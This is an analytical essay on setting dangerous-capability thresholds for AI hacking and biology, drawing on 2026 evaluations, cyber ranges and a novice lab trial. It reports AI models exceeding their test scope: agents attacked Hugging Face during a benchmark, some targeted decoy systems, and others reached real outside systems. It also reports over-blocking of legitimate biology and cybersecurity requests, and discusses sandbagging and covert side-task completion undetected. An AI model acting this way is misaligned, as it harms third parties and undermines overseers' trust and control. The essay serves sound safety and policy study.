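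Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. A threshold could then refer to, say, a five-person group with $50,000 and three months. They also recommend monitoring after release and forecasting how much an existing model might improve with better tools. They would still keep testing before release, and Anthropic's results support this, since a new model in the same simple set-up made a very large difference.

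Tests can also overstate a model's capability if its training data included the answers. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. This was one reason the company turned to undiscovered flaws, which have no published answers. The other was that Mythos Preview had come so close to the maximum score on older benchmarks that they no longer measured much. New benchmarks also reach this point quickly. Mythos Preview took full control in about half of ExploitBench's cases in May, and by 1 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

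A saturated test can also leave a developer unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. In September, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the model's effect on simulated people.

Models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart thought that extra training could force a model to show its real ability, but only where people already have examples of good answers to train it on. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but Anthropic also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. A clean result is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

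A hacking test can cause the harm it is meant to warn of. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running the ExploitGym benchmark when they did so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the company gave models ExploitGym's hardest tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers therefore need strong containment before they run such a test, so they cannot rely on a capability trigger to prompt that containment.

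### The models that followed

By November 2026, Mythos Preview was three versions behind Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI had passed one of its own thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

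In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It ran more tests and delayed parts of the model's development and release before it was sure. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI had built a replacement for ExploitBench from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August, because some ExploitBench answers might have been in the training data. On this test, Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

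Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits, including one that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. These tests included protection that was absent when Anthropic's 181 Firefox exploits were tested. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections against misuse and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

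Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Memory may account for part of both scores, since the vulnerabilities were already public. Mozilla's experience is more informative. Its engineers had used successive Claude models on Firefox all year, leaving fewer and subtler bugs each time, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. This weakens the argument from curl that heavily searched code has little left for a better model to find, although Mozilla did not give the budget for each search.

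Biology tests are much less conclusive. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

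The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave expert teams demanding research tasks as proxies for weapons work, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

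A model can evidently save experts weeks of work without supplying the judgement that CB-2 concerns. Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses each major system card, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold but objected that Anthropic had not specified what result would have. Without a set cutoff, each new model can be slightly better than the last and still be judged below the threshold, and he doubted that this method would identify the decisive step in advance.

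### Where to set the threshold

A usable threshold has to specify more than a skill. For hacking, it needs to state whether the model must find flaws, exploit them or do both, how well protected the targets are, how much human help is allowed, what budget and tools the tester uses, and how often the model must succeed. The required success rate alone can change whether a model meets the threshold. Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox twice in several hundred attempts, which would meet a threshold requiring a single success but not one requiring reliability.

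OpenAI's Critical definition is fairly specific about how well protected the target systems must be and how much human help the model can have, but "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels" leave room for judgement. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether Mythos Preview already met OpenAI's definition, five months before OpenAI applied that definition to Astra.

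The certainty a developer needs before acting depends on the losses that acting would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if the model has it, and *C* the losses caused by the response. Responding is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose that delaying a model by three months costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. The developer should delay it if the probability that it is dangerous is above 10%. Better protection for the weights might cost $10 million and prevent $2 billion of damage, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.5%. These numbers are invented and real estimates would be rough, but a single threshold for both responses would be wrong for at least one of them. OpenAI's August announcement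 is consistent with this reasoning, since "cannot rule out" was enough for a delay and more tests.

A trigger that fires too early restricts harmless users. In August, Anthropic loosened the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much legitimate work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Pogorelec reports Anthropic's assurance that protection was as strong as before. If that is right, more than half of the earlier cybersecurity blocks had prevented no misuse. Blocked users still got an answer from an older model. Some of the unnecessary blocking came from imprecise filters rather than the threshold itself, but a lower threshold makes more models subject to such filters.

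A trigger that fires too late can lead to much more harm than one that fires too early, and the closest real example is the Hugging Face attack. Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, was not involved, so the attack came from models that the company had not placed at that level. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its controls, which would have been more useful before the attack. Developers leave a buffer by acting on easier tests, but it may not give enough warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the easier task and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, or that both abilities may arrive together. There was a jump of this kind between Opus 4.6, which produced almost no working Firefox exploits, and Mythos Preview, which produced 181 one model generation later.

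A trigger can also fire on a capability that is already public. In the formula, *H* is only the harm that a response would still prevent. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, *H* may fall from $10 billion to $500 million, and a $1 billion delay would not be worthwhile even if the model were certainly dangerous. A threshold set in April 2026 at the ability to find serious unknown flaws would have had this problem, because Opus 4.6 and its competitors could already find them. Since September, Anthropic's public Fable models have let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but their safeguards block requests to write exploits.

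## What stands between a demonstrated capability and real harm?

A capability test shows what a model can do. An attacker who uses the model also has to overcome barriers to exploitation, such as getting materials, entering a network or avoiding a security team. Most attacks involve several such steps, and the attack fails if the attacker fails at any one of them. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

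P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each *p* is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. The table applies the formula to two attacks, using invented numbers. In both, a new model raises the attacker's chance of completing one step from 5% to 90%.

| | Network attack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Step that the model improves | Writing a working exploit: 5%, then 90% | Making a sound plan: 5%, then 90% |
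| Other steps | Finding a flaw 80%, entering the network 50%, avoiding detection 50%, causing damage 50% | Getting materials and equipment 20%, doing the laboratory work 0.1%, causing wide harm 50% |
| Total chance before | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Total chance after | 9% | 0.009% |
| Expected successes per 1,000 attempts | 5, then 90 | 0.005, then 0.09 |

Both totals rise eighteenfold, because 90% is 18 times 5%. The improvement adds 85 successes per 1,000 attempts in the network attack, where writing the exploit was the step most likely to fail, but less than 0.1 in the biological attack, because almost everyone still fails in the laboratory.

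A small chance of success can still matter if the damage is large enough. Suppose ten groups a year try the biological attack and one success would cause $1 trillion in damage. The better plan then adds $850 million a year in expected damage. That is half of what the better exploit adds across 1,000 network attacks that each cause $20 million in damage if they succeed.

### Repeated attempts and linked steps

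Even an unreliable model can be useful for writing exploits, because an attacker can make repeated attempts and test each one on a private copy of the software. Unreliability is a greater obstacle to entering a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can also repeat the whole chain on other targets. If the chance of success is 0.5% per target, attacking 50 independent targets gives a 22% chance of at least one success. If it is 9% per target, the chance is 99%.

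However, the steps are often linked, and multiplying their average chances can then give a badly wrong answer. Suppose attackers can always enter half of all organisations unnoticed, because those organisations are badly run, and can never enter the other half. Multiplying the 50% average chance of entry by the 50% average chance of avoiding detection gives 25%, but the true chance of doing both is 50%, because the same organisations fail to prevent entry and to detect it. Repeated attempts also help less than expected, since 100 attempts on a well-run organisation would all fail. And if thousands of organisations use the same flawed program, one exploit may work against all of them, so many attacks can succeed at around the same time.

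A model that helps at every step increases an attacker's chance of success more than one that helps only at the weakest step. If the chance of success at each of the five steps of the network attack rose to 90%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would be 59%, not 9%.

### Barriers to hacking

A hacker needs skill, time and money to prepare an attack, and then has to get into the network and past its layers of defence. The target may detect the intruder at any point, or may already have patched the flaw the hacker planned to use. The best public evidence on how models perform against these barriers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help.

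AISI's test range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in that range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges a month later.

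AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but not in this one. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
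| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Such jumps from failure to near-certain success are to be expected when an attack requires a long chain of steps. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps finishes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 97% per step it finishes 38% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. A fairly small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does, so the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the number of completed attacks.

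Skill, time and cost are much lower barriers than they were. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its ranges.

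AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the public would not get the same help from the released versions. Safeguards are therefore another barrier to harm, but they don't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights.

Entry is harder to assess. A setup mistake in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but effectively began with a foothold. The Last Ones also assumed that the attacker already had access to the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

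Real networks can be easier to enter than a carefully built test range. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The organisations that ran those systems had no reason to expect an attack, whether from an AI company's test or from a criminal.

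Layered defences did not stop either Astra model on Zero Energy, a range with automated security controls that AISI designed with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyberdefence agency. But the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, so some systems still resist a model that beat AISI's hardest range every time.

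Detection is the largest gap in this evidence. None of AISI's ranges had a security team watching and responding. The Last Ones did not penalise models for setting off alerts, and AISI concluded in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy leaves the same doubt about the Astra models. A model that generates suspicious activity for 15 hours might fail in most monitored networks even if it succeeds in every unmonitored one. But some of Irregular's 22 shorter tasks involved evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, so it is risky to assume that defenders will always detect a model.

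A patch blocks an attack completely, but only for organisations that install it. The NCSC's annual review, covered in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), found that state-backed hackers often rely on flaws that the software maker has fixed but the victim hasn't patched. A model therefore doesn't need to find new flaws to help hackers attack many victims.

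### Barriers to biological weapons

Much of the work in biology is practical and takes months or years to learn. METR (2026) noted that early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear how much such a model could help a novice in the lab.

The largest public trial of this question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found that models helped much less than their test scores suggested. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour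 sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 model users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 participants without a model (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. Model users did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that using a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling.

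Forecasters had expected many more people to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their pooled forecast was that 27% of the model users and 12% of the internet group would finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the model made no difference.

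The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so they did not measure two of the barriers, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could study at night, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks, none of which the trial allowed.

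The age of the models is a bigger problem for policy. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants had failed before they needed any practical skill. In one task, they had to choose the right materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that 56 model users had chosen correctly but only 12 of them completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. But only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been 41%, not 21%.

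The models' own bad advice caused some of these failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. If all 60 model users who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a rough upper estimate because the 29 who did choose correctly were probably more able than the rest, and it covers only one of several tasks.

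Planning exercises with newer models cannot settle the matter. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection ran a trial in which novices planned how to make a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam nor the rival model Kimi K3 gave them meaningful help, but the sample was small and one participant's result was very unusual. The trial could not measure skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. In November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

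Other evidence suggests that practical judgement is still a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents understood earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. This barrier therefore looks less durable than a shortage of materials, because better training could teach a model to use what it knows. Working scientists, who have the skills that novices lack, also get less help from AI in the laboratory than in the rest of their research, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT (described in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

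### Which barriers fall first

Some barriers, such as a confusing network with hundreds of places to look, only make an attack slow, tedious or expensive. Others stop it however long the attacker works. A machine with no connection to the outside can't be attacked remotely, and a patch blocks an attack that needs the flaw it fixes. In their April assessment of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues warned that defences that only slow an attack may become much weaker against attackers who use models, and they recommended keeping those that stop it.

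Automation weakens tedious barriers first because they deter attackers by requiring labour, which models can supply cheaply. Suppose a criminal expects to earn $5,000 from extorting a small firm, but breaking in takes 100 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The attack would cost $10,000 and lose money. If a model could do the work for $168, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, the attack would be very profitable even though the firm's defences had not changed. Many firms are like this one, safe only because attacking them isn't worth the effort.

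Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point when he launched the agency's annual review in November. He expected incidents to rise sharply because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years, not because AI had made new kinds of attack possible.

A barrier that blocks one route may not block the next. A patched browser is safe from the old exploit but not from a flaw that nobody has found yet, so an attacker with a model that finds new flaws can get past the patch with enough effort. Only a few barriers, such as physical separation, work even when the defender has missed a flaw, and people get around even those by bribing an insider or carrying in an infected device.

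In biology, the materials barrier can block some attempts outright, because a chatbot cannot supply a controlled sample and suppliers who screen DNA orders can refuse a sale. Hands-on skill is mostly a matter of effort, since people learn it by practice. In the trial, more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. This gives some reason to think that skill is less of an obstacle than experts believed, at least for simple tasks. Models have not reduced the effort of lab practice as they have the effort of writing code, because each failed attempt still takes days and uses real materials. Laboratory automation could make practice easier.

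### Who gains, attackers or defenders?

Defenders also benefit when AI makes software flaws easier to find, because they can search their own software with the same cheap labour. The balance between attackers and defenders depends on which side makes better use of that labour, and when.

The usual precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to find ones that crash it. A University of Wisconsin study published in 1990 found that random input crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix tools tested. Much better fuzzers appeared in the 2010s. According to Carlini and colleagues, people feared that large-scale fuzzing would let attackers find flaws faster, and at first it did. Then software makers adopted the tools. In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source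 projects, and by 2023 it had helped maintainers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, with a difficult period before defenders come out ahead.

The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but imperfect. When a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person must still work out whether anyone can exploit it. The best models do both, so attackers get more from them than from fuzzers. Defenders also had years to adapt to each generation of fuzzers, while new models arrive every few months. And OSS-Fuzz exists because a rich company chose to fund it.

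Defenders have advantages in the long run. They can search new code for flaws before they ship it, while attackers have yet to see it. One repair protects every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Defenders also own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on them, which the NCSC's review gives as a reason to expect the structural advantage to stay with them. The agency added that the advantage is "not a given" and needs investment.

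Whether defenders can fix every flaw that attackers could find depends partly on whether different searches find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model finds 95 of them in each thorough search. If every search finds the same 95, a defender who searches first and repairs them leaves nothing for an attacker using the same model to find. If each search misses a different five at random, the attacker will almost certainly find one that the defender missed. Stronger models also find flaws that earlier ones could not, as Mozilla's engineers saw with each new Claude model in 2026. Defenders therefore keep their lead only if they get each new model before attackers do, at least until a program has no flaws left worth finding.

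The transition is harder because protecting everyone from a flaw takes longer than finding it. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Suppose organisations install a patch at a steady rate over 60 days. If attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, the average organisation is exposed to it for about two days. If they need one day, the average exposure is 29 days, about 15 times as long, even though the patch and the organisations are the same. In the April assessment, Mythos Preview turned one already public Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000.

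Large numbers of patches make this worse for slow organisations. The Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month in autumn 2026, and big technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. Each fix makes careful users safer, but an organisation that falls behind has a growing list of publicly known vulnerabilities, in addition to those that Anthropic's partners had found and nobody had yet fixed.

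Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks defenders are also slower to automate for a reason that better models won't remove. He argues, as Martin reported in September, that software learns well from clear signals, and that an attacker knows at once whether an exploit worked, while a defender often has no comparable sign of success. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon advises defenders to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, while they keep improving security in the traditional way.

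His argument applies best to defending a running network. Software makers do have a clear signal when they search their own code before release, because they can check whether a flaw is real and whether the repair works, and a mistake breaks nothing outside the test. Defenders will probably gain here first, and hospitals and councils that run old equipment will be the last to benefit.

### What happened in real attacks

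Attacks did not visibly rise for several months after highly capable models became public, though they should have if those models had removed the main barriers. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the summer of 2026, but by late September experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported that they had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. By then, Anthropic had offered a public Mythos-class model for nearly five months, although with safeguards against hacking.

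Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agentic frameworks, which let a model plan and carry out an attack by itself. Security professionals had originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

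OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the timing is weak evidence that the release caused the rise. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs mainly to widely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Resold access could include the newest models, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Models much less capable than Mythos Preview, used against old mistakes, could account for everything the agency described.

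The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. The barriers that fell were those that took effort to overcome, while detection and patching still worked for organisations that had them. This evidence should be read with some caution, because an agency that learns about attacks from victims will see the noisy ones first. A quiet attack with a better model might not appear in its figures for months, if ever. The NCSC warned that future frameworks may be stealthier.

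The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has been falling for years. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average gap between a patch and the first known exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, and at five days in 2023. No model available in 2023 could have caused much of that drop, which professional criminals and better tools were enough to produce. AI may shorten the gap further, but a short gap by itself is poor evidence of AI-assisted attacks.

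Sceptics were right in the spring that a model's exploit scores would not lead straight to a wave of disasters. But the more serious cases, including the 2025 espionage campaign and the intrusion at Hugging Face, showed that a model can carry out most of an attack on a real organisation. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyberdefence services, argued in August that testing models by themselves understates the risk. The autumn attacks, which combined ordinary models with good frameworks, support that view.

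### Setting a threshold when barriers can fall

Barriers are a legitimate reason to set a capability threshold higher. In the chain model, if a regulator accepts a chance *A* that the whole chain succeeds, and the other steps together have a chance *B* of succeeding, the chance of success at the model's step can rise to *A* divided by *B* before the trigger has to fire.

For the biological attack in the first table, the probabilities of the steps other than planning multiply to 0.01%. If the regulator accepts a 0.005% chance of success per attempt, the threshold is a 50% chance that an attacker using the model makes a sound plan. If better coaching and laboratory automation then raise the chance of completing the practical work from 0.1% to 1%, the other steps multiply to 0.1% and the threshold falls to 5%. A model that was safely below the old threshold could be far above the new one, although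 neither the model nor the regulator's tolerance for risk has changed.

Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to put them in a law, but a rule can state which barriers its threshold relies on and what evidence would show that one no longer holds. For hacking, the obvious tests are a cyber range with an active security team and one that a model must enter from outside. If a model succeeded in both, a developer could no longer cite the risk of detection or the difficulty of getting in as a reason to wait. For biology, the equivalent would be a laboratory trial in which novices with a current model did much better than novices without one. Hong and colleagues argue for a policy that adapts to repeated trials and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

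The review also has to keep up with new models, but laboratory studies are slow, as Anthropic found with its own. The analysis of what went wrong in the 2025 trial appeared in November 2026, when the models that participants had used were more than a year old. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it at the first opportunity.

One way to handle the delay is to make the higher threshold temporary. A developer or regulator could rely on a barrier for, say, six months, after which the threshold would drop to the lower level unless someone produced new evidence that the barrier still held. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the barrier, which seems right for biological weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic. The case is weaker for hacking, because attackers already have capable models, an automatic drop would also restrict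 many defenders, and incident reports can show fairly quickly whether detection and patching still work.

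## If rivals catch up within months, what do limits on release achieve?

A developer can withhold its own dangerous model, but others keep working, and eventually one of them publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. The benefit of limiting release depends on how long that takes and what defenders do in the meantime.

### Copying gets cheaper

Each record-setting model tends to cost more to train than the last, because developers keep using more computing power. But reproducing a given level of performance gets less expensive as chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If that rate held, a capability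 that cost $1 billion to reach would cost $100 million two years later and $1 million after six.

One model is weak evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, but other measurements are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

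In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner concludes from this trend that nobody can keep dangerous AI away from bad actors indefinitely. She distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier (the best current models) from rules aimed at a fixed capability. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a government can watch them all. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and the number of people who can build or run one grows every year.

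Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Her alternative is to use the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, in which defenders can prepare. Modest restrictions can extend the buffer by delaying wide availability. Better tests and forecasts can also give defenders more time, because they learn sooner what attackers will be able to do. A capability-based trigger helps in this second way, even if it delays no release.

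Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse, because society has long experience of adapting to people misusing dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines that escape human control.

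Bernardi and colleagues distinguished measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability once it has spread. They compared the first to cutting carbon emissions and the second to building flood defences. Society can adapt by making harmful use harder, by stopping that use from doing damage, or by limiting the consequences of the damage. For an attack on a power grid, this might mean better detection of intruders, AI-assisted defence, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repairs. They defined resilience as the capacity to adapt and proposed it as a complement to controls on models.

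### How long is the gap?

In April 2026, IAPS cited an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in general ability. On that basis, it expected rivals to match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November, or sooner. On 16 June, ahead of the September estimate, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

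Researchers usually measure the lag by matching an open-weight model to the closed model it performs most like and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI thought the tests slightly understated open-weight models' abilities, because the testers had not tried to maximise the models' performance.

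A later estimate is at the long end of that range. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking ability to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models.

On general ability, the gap looks shorter. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, then drops, so a single reading can mislead. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

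The newest estimate of how far rivals trail in hacking is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model could finish AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

| Source | Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Approximate lag |
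|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
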